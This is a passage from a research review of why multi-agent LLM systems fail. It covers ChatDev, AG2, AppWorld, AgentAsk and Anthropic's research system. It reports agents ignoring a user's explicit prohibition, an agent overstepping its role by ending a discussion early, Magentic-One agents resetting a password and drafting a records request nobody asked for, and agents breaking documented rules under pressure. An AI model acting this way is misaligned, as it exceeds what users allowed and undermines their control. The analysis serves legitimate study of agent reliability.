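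FM-1.1 does not cover unstated limits, because there is no specification to disobey. When Magentic-One tried to reset a password, for example, a labeller using MAST might mark the repeated logins as step repetition, and perhaps also mark a failure to ask for clarification. No category obviously covers the reset itself, which is what worried the researchers. The same is true of the draft freedom of information request, unless the labeller considers it a derailment. But the agents wrote the request to complete their assigned task, so they were still pursuing the objective.

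FM-1.2 looks more promising for studying limits, because a role belongs to a particular agent. If a tester that may only report bugs fixes one, the trace shows whose limit it was and who broke it. In earlier versions of the paper, Cemri and colleagues connect this mode with research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, which depend on people keeping to their place in a strict hierarchy.

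The 1.5% share is hard to interpret, though, because it fits several explanations that call for different responses. Agents may have kept to their roles, or their role specifications may have listed duties but few prohibitions, leaving little to violate. In many frameworks, the software also determines whose turn it is and which tools each agent has, so an agent couldn't do another agent's job even if its model produced the text for it. And if the tester's unauthorised fix works, the run reaches its goal and the breach is easy to miss.

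### No mode for too many agents

MAST has no mode for creating too many subagents. Suppose an orchestrator creates thirty to check three prices. A labeller could record step repetition if the subagents redo each other's searches, or unawareness of termination conditions if the orchestrator keeps creating them after it has all three prices. If the buyer had written "use no more than three agents", the thirty would violate the task specification. But if the subagents each do something slightly different, finish on time and break no written rule, none of the 14 modes applies. MAST also has no mode for a run that costs far more than the task was worth.

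The systems studied help to explain the gap, because most had a fixed set of agents. MetaGPT always has a product manager, architect and engineer, and Magentic-One's Orchestrator can choose only among four other agents. A taxonomy built from traces can include only the failures that occur in them, and an orchestrator that can't create agents will never produce the failure of creating too many. Saturation on these traces therefore doesn't mean that the list is complete for systems where the orchestrator decides the size of the team.

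## ChatDev: disobeyed tasks and roles, and attempts at repair

ChatDev is a simulated software company. A user types a request of a sentence or two, and agents with job titles such as chief executive and programmer turn it into a small program. Cemri and colleagues took some of their clearest examples of disobedience from ChatDev's traces, and they also tried to repair the system. In one of these examples the user stated a limit, so we can follow what happened to it, whereas nobody seems to have stated the limits that the agents crossed in the Magentic-One incidents.

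### How the simulated company works

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into design, coding and testing. *Think-on-Process* (2024) counts documentation as a fourth phase. In the design phase, the agents decide what to build. In the coding phase, a programmer writes a first version and then fills in what is missing. Testing starts with a review, in which one agent reads the code, and ends with a system test, in which the software runs the program and returns any error messages.

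Only two agents talk at a time. The instructor gives directions, and the assistant carries them out and replies. In a review, for instance, the reviewer points out a fault and the programmer changes the code. Before replying, the assistant can ask for details, such as the exact name of a missing software library. Qian and colleagues added this step because vague instructions often led to faulty code. But the assistant can ask only its partner. The user takes no further part after typing the request, so if the request is unclear, the two agents have to decide what it means.

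A conversation ends when the assistant begins its reply with an agreed marker word, when two rounds of changes leave the code as it was, or after ten rounds. The marker is supposed to mean that the pair has reached a consensus, but it shows only that one agent wrote it. None of these endings shows that the result meets the user's request.

The next phase receives the solution but not the conversation behind it. This keeps the agents' prompts short, but later agents never see an objection that a reviewer raised and then dropped. The customer's request is less likely to be lost, because the role prompts in ChatDev's published code give it to every agent word for word. In a star arrangement, by contrast, a subagent usually depends on whatever the orchestrator put in the brief.

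Qian and colleagues measured whether the finished code still had placeholders, whether it ran, and how close it was in meaning to the request, which they judged by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. This comparison would probably miss a single broken prohibition, since a game that breaks it is still the same kind of game. They also noticed that agents often added features nobody had asked for, such as a graphical interface or a higher level of difficulty, and counted this as a possible benefit. A user who wants a plain program would have to forbid the extras and rely on the agents to obey.

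### The forbidden word list

In Wordle, a player has six tries to guess a five-letter word. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard version with a new word each day, but its program chose words from a fixed list. They then asked more explicitly for a new word each day "without having a fixed word bank". ChatDev again delivered a program with a fixed list, along with new errors.

The ban was part of the request, which ChatDev includes in every agent's prompts, so it wasn't lost when work passed from one agent to another. The planning may have contributed to the failure. In the design phase, ChatDev's agents choose the form of the product and the programming language, and neither decision requires them to work out where the words will come from. That left the problem to the programmer. A game without a stored list has to get its words from somewhere else, such as an online dictionary,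 and typing a list into the code is much easier. Qian and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, when agents building information systems used fixed placeholder data instead of connecting to a database. They attributed this to vague requirements, but the second Wordle request was clear about the list.

ChatDev's checks then missed the fixed word list. The standard prompt for the reviewer includes an instruction to confirm that the project conforms to the user's task, but in practice reviewers mostly discussed other things. Qian and colleagues found that unimplemented methods alone took up 34.85% of the discussion in reviews, and that reviewers also often looked for missing imports, unused classes and possible infinite loops. A fixed word list causes none of these problems. The system test can't catch it either, because a game with a fixed list runs without an error message.

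The request was also hard to interpret. The original Wordle stored its answers as a list in its web page's code, so "standard" and "no fixed word bank" are hard to reconcile. A human programmer might have asked whether a downloaded dictionary would count as a fixed bank. ChatDev has no step for asking the user, so its agents had to guess, but the one option the user had ruled out was a list in the code.

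In a second example, with no such conflict, the user asked for a two-player chess game that accepts moves in classical notation, such as "Qd4" to move the queen to square d4. ChatDev's program required the coordinates of the starting and finishing squares. The user would notice this on the first move and could ask for a correction.

Neither program affected anything outside itself, so both cases are closer to missed requirements than to the buyer's forbidden quote form. But the Wordle instruction is a prohibition, like "don't contact anyone", and the agents didn't follow it even though each had its exact wording. Copying a limit into every brief therefore doesn't ensure that agents follow it.

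### The product officer that ended the conversation

Cemri and colleagues' example of a disobeyed role comes from the design phase, when the chief executive (CEO) and chief product officer (CPO) agents are supposed to decide together what to build. The CPO ends the conversation without the CEO's consent. The 2023 paper doesn't list a CPO among ChatDev's roles, though the published code has one.

ChatDev's published prompt for this conversation lets either agent end it once both have given their opinions and agree. The CPO was therefore allowed to end the discussion, but did so before this condition was met. The condition was in the CPO's own prompt, so again the agent had been given the limit but didn't follow it. The software then treated the marker word as proof of agreement. A developer could fix this fault without changing any prompt by making the software wait for the marker from both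 agents.

Qian and colleagues already knew that agents in such conversations may swap roles, repeat instructions or give fake replies. They responded with detailed role prompts that set out each agent's duties, constraints and stopping conditions. The CPO broke such a stopping condition by exiting early.

The breach may have made no difference to the program if the CEO would have agreed anyway. It matters more when the two agents still have something to settle. Cemri and colleagues saw cases in which the CPO ended the discussion before the agents had fully addressed the constraints. Later phases then receive a decision with no record that the discussion was incomplete.

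### Three more programs, then five

Cemri and colleagues tested two repairs on 32 requests for small programs, mainly games and utilities. They used the same model and user requests as before.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* describes the first repair, which raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, in two ways. One description credits better role specifications alone. In the other, the repair lets only the superior agent end a conversation, so the CPO can no longer end one with the CEO. The revised prompts made both changes, and they also told the agents that verify the code to look for edge cases specific to the task. Because these changes were made together, the result can't show which of them helped. The improved verification might account for all of the gain and the new rule about rank for none of it.

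The second repair raised the score by 15.6 points. ChatDev normally goes through its phases once, but the repaired version repeats them until the chief technology officer (CTO) agent confirms that the programmer has properly dealt with the reviews, or until it reaches a maximum number of rounds. This gives the CTO a veto, but it also gives the team more attempts at each program, which could raise the score no matter who had the veto.

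With 32 tasks, the percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version of ChatDev | Working programs | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 32 | 25.0% | 13% to 42% |
| Revised role prompts | 11 of 32 | 34.4% | 20% to 52% |
| Repeated rounds with CTO approval | 13 of 32 | 40.6% | 26% to 58% |

The first repair produced three more working programs and the second produced five. The confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method for small samples, overlap heavily.

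Overlap is a crude test here, because all three versions attempted the same tasks. A better test would count the programs that went from failing to working and those that went from working to failing. Cemri and colleagues give only the totals, but the gains are uncertain even on the most favourable assumption, that no working program broke. If a repair had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. Three changes would then all go the same way 25% of the time, and five changes about 6% of the time. Neither result meets the usual 5% threshold. If the second repair fixed six programs and broke one, a split at least that uneven would occur 12.5% of the time.

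Models also sample their output at random, so running the original ChatDev again might have produced ten working programs, or six. Repeated runs would show how large this variation is, but the ChatDev results don't include a measure of it.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, ChatDev scored 89.6% originally, 90.3% with the first repair and 91.5% with the second. The repairs therefore solved about one and three more problems, respectively. The original score was already close to the maximum, so the test had little room to show an improvement.

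The better repair still left 19 of the 32 programs failing, and Cemri and colleagues say the improvements weren't substantial. The gains also measure how many programs work, not how well agents obey instructions. A program can start working because a reviewer found a bug, even if no agent follows the user's constraints more closely.

### Mathematics with AG2

The other repair experiment is statistically stronger. In AG2's original maths setup, a student agent works with an assistant that can run Python. Cemri and colleagues randomly chose 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a collection of school maths problems with altered wording or numbers, and ran each version of the setup on them six times.

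The first change was a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. The second replaced the pair with three specialised agents. A problem solver reasons without tools, a coder writes and runs a program, and a verifier compares their solutions and either accepts an answer or asks for more discussion. Only the verifier can end the conversation.

| Version of AG2 | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4o |
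|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Clearer prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three specialised agents | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The clearer prompt raised the score by about five points with either model, or roughly ten of the 200 exercises. The three specialised agents raised it about as much with GPT-4o but by less than one point with GPT-4, which Cemri and colleagues found was not statistically significant (p = 0.4). They report p = 0.03 for both changes with GPT-4o. If they used the paired form of the Wilcoxon test, this is the lowest value that six runs can produce, and it means the changed version scored higher in all six. The result is good evidence that the gains on these 200 exercises weren't luck, but weaker evidence about other kinds of task, including tasks that set limits.

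In this experiment, rewriting the prompt worked at least as well as redesigning the team. Cemri and colleagues found that their prompts and new arrangements left many failures, and they recommended deeper structural changes but didn't test whether these would work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, overstates their results when it credits them with finding that repairs needed such changes "rather than simple prompt or protocol adjustments".

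### From better designs to better models

Cemri and colleagues argue from these results that the failures aren't only the model's fault, since the same model does better in a better-designed system. They also conjecture that better models won't be enough to remove the failures, just as capable people in a human organisation can still fail together if its structure is bad.

The results from AG2 with GPT-4o and an older experiment by Qian and colleagues support the observation reasonably well, while the 32 programs add little. When Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions from ChatDev's prompts and kept the same model, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. They also read the dialogues and reported that a reviewer told to be careful about bugs found more of them, while one without a role gave only general feedback.

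However, much of what counts as "design" here is the wording of a prompt. If a model obeys a clear role description but ignores a vague one, the design was at fault, because the developer can fix the problem by writing more clearly. But a more capable model might have understood the vague description, so the model was at fault too. The experiments can't divide the blame, because both can be at fault in the same failure.

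The first inference is sound but limited. If GPT-4o fails to produce a working program in one arrangement and reliably succeeds in another, it had the necessary ability. That applies at most to the few programs that a repair fixed, and only if GPT-4o would succeed on them again in a second run. The 19 programs that failed even with the better repair may have been beyond GPT-4o in any arrangement, or may have needed a repair that nobody tried.

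The conjecture doesn't follow from the rest, because a better arrangement can help today's model without being necessary for a later one. Testing it would require running the old and new designs with several generations of models to see whether the new design's advantage shrinks. The AG2 comparison comes closest to such a test, with two models and three versions of the system. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-4o didn't improve the original version at all, which fits the conjecture, but two models from the same company are a very small sample.

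Later papers have sometimes cited the 14-mode taxonomy without this hedge. *ToMAS* (2026), a test of how agents keep track of what other agents know, cites it as showing that most failures come from specification and coordination rather than from weaknesses of the base model. The taxonomy can't establish this, because it classifies an agent's failure to follow a clear instruction under "system design issues" whatever the cause.

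### Whether this is just poor instruction-following

A sceptic could say that FM-1.1 is an ordinary instruction-following error, because models often drop one instruction out of several, and that GPT-4o would have written a word list even without a team. The ChatDev example can't rule this out because it doesn't include a comparison with GPT-4o working alone. The simplest check would be to give GPT-4o the Wordle request by itself twenty times and count how often it writes a word list.

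Tests of single models, several of them collected in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), make the explanation plausible. In a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o was given conflicting instructions and obeyed the primary one only 47.0% of the time. In AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark with instructions typical of agents, the best success rate was below 30%. *The Compliance Gap* distinguishes instructions about a result from instructions about a process. These tests cover instructions about a result, such as the Wordle ban, which can be checked by inspecting the output, but they can't cover the CPO's breach of process, because a finished program looks the same whether or not the CEO agreed to the plan.

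Models may be especially likely to lose track of prohibitions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received eight arbitrary rules about format and style near the start of a long conversation. Some rules required the model to write something, and others prohibited something it would normally write. Software checked every later reply, and as the conversation went on, the models obeyed the prohibitions less often but kept following the requirements. "No fixed word bank" is a prohibition of this kind, but ChatDev's conversations are short, so this effect explains at most part of that failure. It also doesn't explain the chess notation error, because the notation was a requirement.

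It isn't clear that newer models have overcome the problem. *ComplexIF* (2026) reports that leading models now score close to the maximum on older tests with a single request. When users add constraints over several turns, the models satisfy only 37.5% of the individual constraints on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely improves on Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen3.5's score rises only from 14.8% to 22.2% when the model's size increases from 4 to 27 billion parameters. These aren't the strongest models of late 2026, but the results support part of the conjecture, since larger and newer models still miss many constraints. They also support the sceptic, because a badly designed team can't explain these failures.

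Other results show much larger differences between models. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) examines how well models keep to constraints while developing ideas over several turns. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, violation rates under pressure ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for the older Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. The judges disagree too much for any single rate to be reliable, but under both, some models broke constraints far more often than others in the same conditions. This reverses the ChatDev argument, because here the conditions stay the same and the model changes, so the failures can't be due only to the design.

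Developers can also train models to follow such rules. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding models that, without specific training on constraints, lost the habit of following them in later training. In more than half of the agent tasks, the model received no reward because it had violated its standing instructions before anyone evaluated the code. The developers added artificial requirements to the training tasks and used examples in which a model solved the task and met the requirements. This approach treats disobedience as a fault in the model and does not change how agents work together.

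Design still affects whether 2026 models obey. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested agents on three computer operations tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. Every model tested broke rules more often when the surrounding software pushed it to persist. Adding a user who questioned the agent returned the violation rate to its level without that software, while a quiet user made little difference. A prompt provided part of the benefit of a questioning user. These experiments give better evidence than the 32 programs do that the same model can keep a limit in one arrangement and break it in another. ChatDev's user is quiet by design, since nobody outside the team can question an agent between the request and the finished program.

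## Information that never reaches the agent that needs it

ChatDev puts the user's full request in every agent's prompts. In other teams, each agent has only part of the information and depends on the others for the rest. Cemri and colleagues give a failed login to AppWorld's simulated phone app as an example of how this can go wrong.

In the AppWorld team of agents, a supervisor receives the task and has the user's name, contact details and login credentials. Each of the other agents operates one app and can read that app's documentation. For example, the phone agent can look up how to log in to the phone app, but it has to get the credentials from the supervisor. The app agents' prompts include an instruction to ask the supervisor whenever they need clarification.

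### A login in six steps

1. The supervisor tells the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username, and gives it a password.
2. The phone agent runs code that displays the phone app's documentation.
3. The documentation describes the username as "Your account phone_number".
4. The phone agent tries to log in with the email address anyway.
5. The app returns the message "Invalid credentials".
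6. The phone agent tells the supervisor that the credentials are incorrect and asks for the correct username and password.

The last message omits that the username has to be a phone number, which the supervisor could probably have supplied because it has the user's contact details. But the supervisor doesn't ask what kind of username the app expects, the logins keep failing, and the team never completes the task. Cemri and colleagues call this information withholding.

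The phone agent asked a question, as its prompt required, but the question gave the supervisor no reason to think that an email address was the wrong kind of username. A supervisor that looked up the credentials again would probably find the same email address and send it back.

Withholding may be only part of the explanation. In step 4, the phone agent used an email address immediately after reading documentation that called for a phone number. If its model had connected the two, it could have asked for the number before trying to log in. The model may have failed to apply what it had read, and so had no conclusion to pass on. Or it may have given the supervisor's explicit instruction more weight than the documentation. The trace is consistent with all three explanations.

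### Four faults with the same symptom

Someone who read only the supervisor's messages would see it repeatedly send an email address. Four of the MAST failure modes could produce this symptom. The traces and repairs below are illustrations based on the login.

| Mode | What the full trace would contain | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Information withholding | The phone agent has read the rule about phone numbers but leaves it out of its message | Make agents quote the relevant documentation when they report an error |
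| Ignored other agent's input | The phone agent reports the rule, and the supervisor sends the email address again | Make the supervisor respond to each reported fact before it retries |
| Fail to ask for clarification | The supervisor learns only that the login failed, and guesses when it could ask why | Prompt the supervisor to ask for the cause of an error |
| Loss of conversation history | The supervisor receives the rule, but the rule later drops out of its context | Store confirmed facts outside the conversation |

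The real trace combines two of these faults, since the phone agent left out the rule and the supervisor didn't ask for it. *ToMAS* describes another AppWorld trace, closer to ignored input, in which the Spotify agent requests an access token but the supervisor keeps working with account passwords.

To tell whether an agent withheld information or had lost it from its history, we need a record of what was in the agent's context when it wrote the message. A log of messages alone isn't enough, because the software may have already cut the documentation from the agent's prompt.

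Cemri and colleagues also calculated how strongly the labels in their data correlate, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means two labels always occur together. The correlations among these four modes range from about −0.02 to 0.39. The highest in the taxonomy is 0.63, between losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation. Cemri and colleagues take the mostly low values as a sign that the modes are distinct, but warn that an LLM judge might confuse modes with similar symptoms. Low correlations can't rule out such confusion, because a judge that chose one of two confusable labels at random each time would also rarely assign both to the same trace.

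### What another agent needs to know

Cemri and colleagues think many of these failures share a cause, which they call a collapse of "theory of mind", the psychological term for the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In agents, the collapse occurs when a model writes a message without correctly estimating what information the recipient lacks. In the login example, a sender that tracked what information the supervisor had would have noticed that the supervisor hadn't seen the documentation.

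For this reason, they doubt that message standards alone will solve the problem. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent to Agent give messages from different companies' tools and agents a common format. But the failures in MAST-Data also occurred between agents in the same framework that wrote to each other in ordinary language. The supervisor could read the phone agent's message, but the message was incomplete, and a standard format would not have added the missing information.

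The same paper's appendix nevertheless lists standardized communication protocols as a remedy for misalignment between agents. The two positions are compatible if a standard also specifies what a message must contain. For example, an error report with a mandatory field for "what the documentation requires" would probably have exposed the problem with the username. HyperAgent already uses such a template, in which the planner fills in one field for context and another for the request. The planner could put a prohibition in either field, but the template has no separate field for limits, so a forgotten prohibition doesn't leave a visible blank.

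Cemri and colleagues expect a full solution to need both better message content and models trained to infer what other agents need. They argue that ordinary pre-training doesn't prepare models to make that inference. Their experiments with ChatDev and AG2 tested improved prompts and a new team structure separately, but didn't measure how well agents judged what others needed to know, so they can't show whether poor modelling of other agents caused the failures.

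*ToMAS*, a small study from September 2026, comes closer to a test. It took MAST-Data traces labeled as showing misalignment between agents and tried to turn each one into a question about what another agent knew. A trace qualified only if one agent had an identifiable role, belief or intention and a second agent acted without taking it into account. The trace also had to contain enough evidence to establish a better action and support a clear question and answer.

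Of the 242 traces they examined, 39 (about 16%) qualified. Twenty-eight of these came from the 53 MetaGPT traces that used GPT-4o. None of the 86 MetaGPT traces that used CodeLlama qualified, often because the model repeated its prompt or got stuck in loops of questions and answers. The researchers had already excluded 258 AG2 maths traces after checking a sample of eight, in which the "other agent" was a program that only ran code and so had no beliefs to misjudge. Two people independently sorted 18 traces and agreed on 17 (kappa 0.92).

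Given these counts, theory of mind seems too broad an explanation for the whole category. The share it explains may not be exactly 16%, though, because a trace could also fail to qualify if it was ambiguous or didn't reveal the right action, and because the original labels came from an LLM judge.

*ToMAS* provides very little evidence on whether training can supply the missing skill. It reports training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the 39 questions and testing it on 28 more from Magentic-One traces. Training barely changed the model's weights, and the trained and untrained versions passed the same two questions with identical answers. The two passes are also weak evidence of skill, because the scoring measured how many words an answer shared with the reference answer.

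*ToMAS* cites stronger evidence of a gap from earlier tests, including the 2025 benchmark LLM-Coordination. Models scored above 80% on questions about their environment but below 40% on questions that required them to work out what a partner knew. *ToMAS* notes that such evidence comes from abstract games, isolated questions and simulated households, so it may not carry over to teams that write software or book appointments.

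*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) compares three small models before and after training that rewarded useful exchanges of information. GPT-5 mini labelled their conversations using the original MAST instructions. After training, agents were less likely to ignore a teammate's input or go ahead without asking for clarification, but the share of conversations in which agents withheld information barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%.

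The agents may still have shared more facts. The MAST label is a judgement about a whole conversation, while the study's disclosure measures track whether agents passed on particular private facts. Even so, training that improves how agents respond to messages may do less to stop them from leaving out information.

### A clarifier at every handoff

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, study the messages themselves. Several annotators went through 824 logs and labelled each message from one agent to another. They reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 and sorted the errors into four types:

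- A *data gap* (29.1%) is a missing detail, such as a unit, a condition or a boundary case.
- *Referential drift* (27.3%) occurs when two agents use the same word for different things, or different words for the same thing.
- *Signal corruption* (36.8%) is a wrong fact or damaged result that later agents accept as true.
- A *capability gap* (6.8%) occurs when an agent receives work that its role doesn't equip it to do.

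Like the MAST percentages, these are shares of the labelled errors, not of runs.

The failed AppWorld login would fit more than one type. The missing rule about phone numbers is a data gap. The failure could also be referential drift, because "username" meant an email address in the supervisor's message and a phone number in the app's documentation. If the supervisor accepted the phone agent's report that the credentials were wrong, a labeller could also call it signal corruption, since the password may have been correct.

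Lin and colleagues then built a clarifier, a small model that inspects each message passing between two agents. The clarifier either lets the message through or asks one of the agents a short question. For instance, it might ask the phone agent what kind of username the app accepts.

They trained this model in two stages. It first imitated a stronger model's decisions about when to ask, whom to ask and what to say. It then learned by reinforcement, a process that adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs earn. One of the rewards for each handoff was:

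$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it asks and the handoff needs no further question} \\ -1 & \text{if it asks and the handoff still needs another question} \\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't ask} \end{cases}$$

Other terms penalized frequent questions and rewarded the correct format. The clarifier also earned a reward at the end of the run if the team solved the task.

Lin and colleagues added the clarifier to four existing frameworks whose agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and tested them on two sets each of maths and programming problems and one set of general-knowledge questions. Average scores rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points with a small model as the clarifier, and by 4.4 to 4.7 points with GPT-5. The improvement of up to 4.69% in the paper's abstract matches the GPT-5 result.

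The clarifier added less than 10% to the cost in the main tests. The abstract also lists the extra delay as less than 10%, but the detailed results include increases of up to 19%. In repeat runs with a different random seed and sampling temperature, the average gains were 2.6 to 3.3 points, although one framework did slightly worse on school maths.

It is less clear that the gains came from repairing handoffs. In the three frameworks with detailed results, an untrained GPT-4o mini clarifier improved scores by only 0.3 to 2.1 points. After the imitation stage, the small clarifier changed scores by −0.1 to 1.1 points, so most of its final gain came from reinforcement learning. That stage rewarded correct final answers, so the clarifier may have learned to put helpful hints in its questions as well as to spot missing information. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare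 it with a clarifier that gives advice at random handoffs, or one that asks questions without hints.

Lin and colleagues also report that a single question was enough for 82.5% of data gaps and 75.4% of signal corruption, but only 58.3% of referential drift and 49.5% of capability gaps. A missing unit is easy to supply once someone asks for it. But if two agents use the same word differently, each may give an answer that it finds clear but that leaves the misunderstanding in place. A question counted as enough when the clarifier had nothing more to ask, whether or not the agents' answers were correct.

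### Debates in which the information does arrive

Agents can also fail after they have received the relevant information. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examines this in debates between three, five or seven agents, usually working on the same question. Each agent first answered alone, then revised its response in later rounds after seeing the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence. Most debates ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds, and a moderator chose the answer if the agents still disagreed.

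The researchers ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. They built their taxonomy from the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Each debate could have several labels.

| Category | What goes wrong | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | The group doesn't detect or repair an error | 94.9% |
| Consensus or decision | The group settles on an answer too early or for bad reasons | 83.4% |
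| Coordination | Roles, the moderator or the procedure cause or worsen the failure | 53.0% |
| Tools and evidence | Agents don't find, share or correctly use evidence | 44.5% |
| Reasoning | An agent misunderstands the question or draws a bad inference | 43.3% |
| Communication | Agents don't exchange or challenge each other's reasoning effectively | 14.2% |

Only 29 of the failed debates (0.9%) are labeled "poor information sharing", largely because agents automatically saw one another's previous answers and reasoning. Some information problems fall under other labels. In 300 debates, agents ignored a tool result or failed to share it, and in 393, the division of roles or access left information missing or caused poor coordination. The 0.9% is therefore weak evidence about systems where an orchestrator decides what each subagent may see.

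Much more often, in 62.1% of the failed debates, agents kept a mistaken view of the question after a correction had appeared. The study compared the failed debates with 500 that ended correctly and, after adjusting for the mix of subjects, found this fault in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Some of the gap may come from the labelling, because the instructions for failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, while those for the comparison didn't reveal the outcome. But the gap is large, and simply containing an error didn't distinguish the failures, since 91.2% of the successful debates also contained at least one.

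Larger teams made worse use of correct answers held by a minority. With three agents, 11.4% of debates started with a correct minority and ended with a wrong answer, while 7.9% started with a correct minority and a wrong majority and ended with a correct answer. With seven agents, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%. Access to evidence made more difference than team size. On two sets of questions that require several linked facts, retrieving documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three to seven agents didn't significantly reduce failures.

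Language models assigned the labels. In a check on 200 failed debates, these matched agreed human labels fairly well, scoring 0.91 out of 1 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the detailed ones. Delegation through files and long chains of tool calls was explicitly outside the study's scope.

### When the missing information is a prohibition

These studies measure whether agents share facts and reach correct answers. Applying them to a limit such as "Don't contact anyone" is an inference. Lin and colleagues do compare a data gap to a brief that forgets a constraint, but their experiments don't test whether constraints survive a handoff. In the furniture buyer's price check, the same errors might look like this:

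| Error | What could happen to "Don't contact anyone" |
|---|---|
| Data gap | The orchestrator asks for supplier B's price and leaves out the ban |
| Referential drift | The buyer means any approach to a supplier, but the subagent takes "contact" to mean a conversation with a person |
| Signal corruption | The plan records the ban as "contact only the three suppliers", and every brief repeats this as the buyer's wish |
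| Capability gap | The subagent receives the ban but can't tell whether a "See price" button sends the firm's details to the supplier |
| Ignored input | The subagent warns that the form will identify the firm, and the orchestrator replies with another request for the price |
| Failure to ask | The subagent isn't sure whether a quote form counts as contact and submits it without checking |
| Lost history | The ban drops out of the subagent's context during a long search |

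Signal corruption may be the hardest of these for a subagent to detect, because the altered limit looks complete and appears to come from the buyer. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists distorted scope among the failures of agents that serve different people or organisations. Vague wording, which also caused problems in Anthropic's research system, makes referential drift more likely.

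A missing prohibition also produces different feedback from a missing fact. The app returned an error when the phone agent used the wrong kind of username, but the subagent will get a price if it submits supplier B's form. It has no sign that a prohibition is missing, so an instruction to ask whenever it needs clarification probably won't help.

A clarifier like Lin and colleagues' could have the same problem. It receives the message, some recent context, and either the user's request or a subgoal. If it gets only the subgoal "find supplier B's price", the brief seems complete. Even if it gets the buyer's full request, its training gives it little incentive to ask about the ban, because it gets zero reward at that handoff for letting the message through, and the final reward depends on whether the price is right. To learn to protect limits, the clarifier would need training tasks that contain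 them and a score that falls when an agent breaks one.

It is more promising for the subagent to ask just before it acts, which is when Magentic-UI asks its user for approval. The subagent could ask, "This form will send our company's name to supplier B. May I submit it?" That gives the orchestrator the detail it needs to recognise the conflict. Asking would still fail if the orchestrator had lost the buyer's wording and couldn't ask the buyer.

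The debate results suggest that teams that settle such questions by agreement also risk overriding a plausible objection. For example, one agent might object that the form counts as contact while six others see no problem. That one objection should be enough to stop an action the team can't undo, even though a majority may be a reasonable guide to a factual answer.

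## Anthropic's research system and the fifty subagents

The best-known example of an orchestrator creating too many subagents comes from Anthropic's Research feature, where the orchestrator, called the lead agent, decides how many to create. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post Anthropic published on 13 June 2025, reports that agents in early versions created 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with too many updates.

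If an agent working alone overestimates how hard a question is, it runs some unnecessary searches. An orchestrator that makes the same mistake can start dozens of agents, each of which searches, reads and reports back separately.

### How the lead agent builds a team

The Research feature searches the web, Google Workspace and other services the user has connected. The lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan to an external memory, because the software cuts off the agent's context at 200,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). A limit in the user's question is more likely to survive this cut if the lead agent has written it into the plan.

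Next, the lead agent writes a brief for each subagent. The subagents search independently, assess each result before they search again, and return their findings. The lead agent combines them and creates more subagents if something is missing. Once it has enough information, a separate agent adds the citations.

In June 2025 the lead agent had to wait for each batch of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they worked. If it created fifty by mistake, it couldn't correct their work until all of them had finished. The subagents couldn't coordinate with one another either, so the complaint about excessive updates is probably about an earlier arrangement that Anthropic doesn't describe.

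Anthropic's engineers looked for such faults by running simulations with the system's real prompts and tools and watching the agents step by step. They saw agents carry on after they had enough results, write search queries that were too long and choose the wrong tools. They responded mainly by rewriting the prompts.

### Three subagents and one shortage

At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one run, a subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, apparently the wrong period, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

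None of these subagents disobeyed its brief. "The semiconductor shortage" can mean either period, and the brief contained nothing about what the other subagents were doing. The fault arose when the lead agent wrote the briefs, which is the second of the four points where the furniture buyer's limits could be lost. Here, though, the briefs left out the division of labour, and Anthropic doesn't mention any limit from the user.

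Anthropic concluded that every brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. It published the resulting prompts in its cookbook, a public collection of sample code. *Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的* (ArthurChiao, 2025) reprints them in English below a Chinese translation of the post. They include a sample brief of about 160 words on the same semiconductor topic. The sample gives the date as 2025, suggests starting with the quarterly reports of large chip makers, ranks original sources above news aggregators, and specifies a dense report with timelines and figures.

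This brief would have prevented the detour to 2021 but not the duplication, because it gives one subagent the whole subject, from factory construction to government policy. If three subagents received it, they would duplicate one another's work even more. To avoid that, the lead agent has to write three different briefs, and its prompt includes a separate instruction to keep the subagents' tasks distinct.

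"Boundaries" here mainly means the borders between subagents' topics. For the price check, a natural boundary would be "supplier B only". The lead agent could put the buyer's ban on contact under the same heading, but the list contains no reminder to do so. Under the published prompt, the lead agent sets precise scope boundaries only "if needed", to keep the research from drifting.

### What the effort rules allow

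Anthropic found that agents are poor at judging how much effort a task deserves, so it wrote rules for this into the prompts. Simple fact-finding requires one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each. Complex research might use more than 10 subagents with clearly divided responsibilities.

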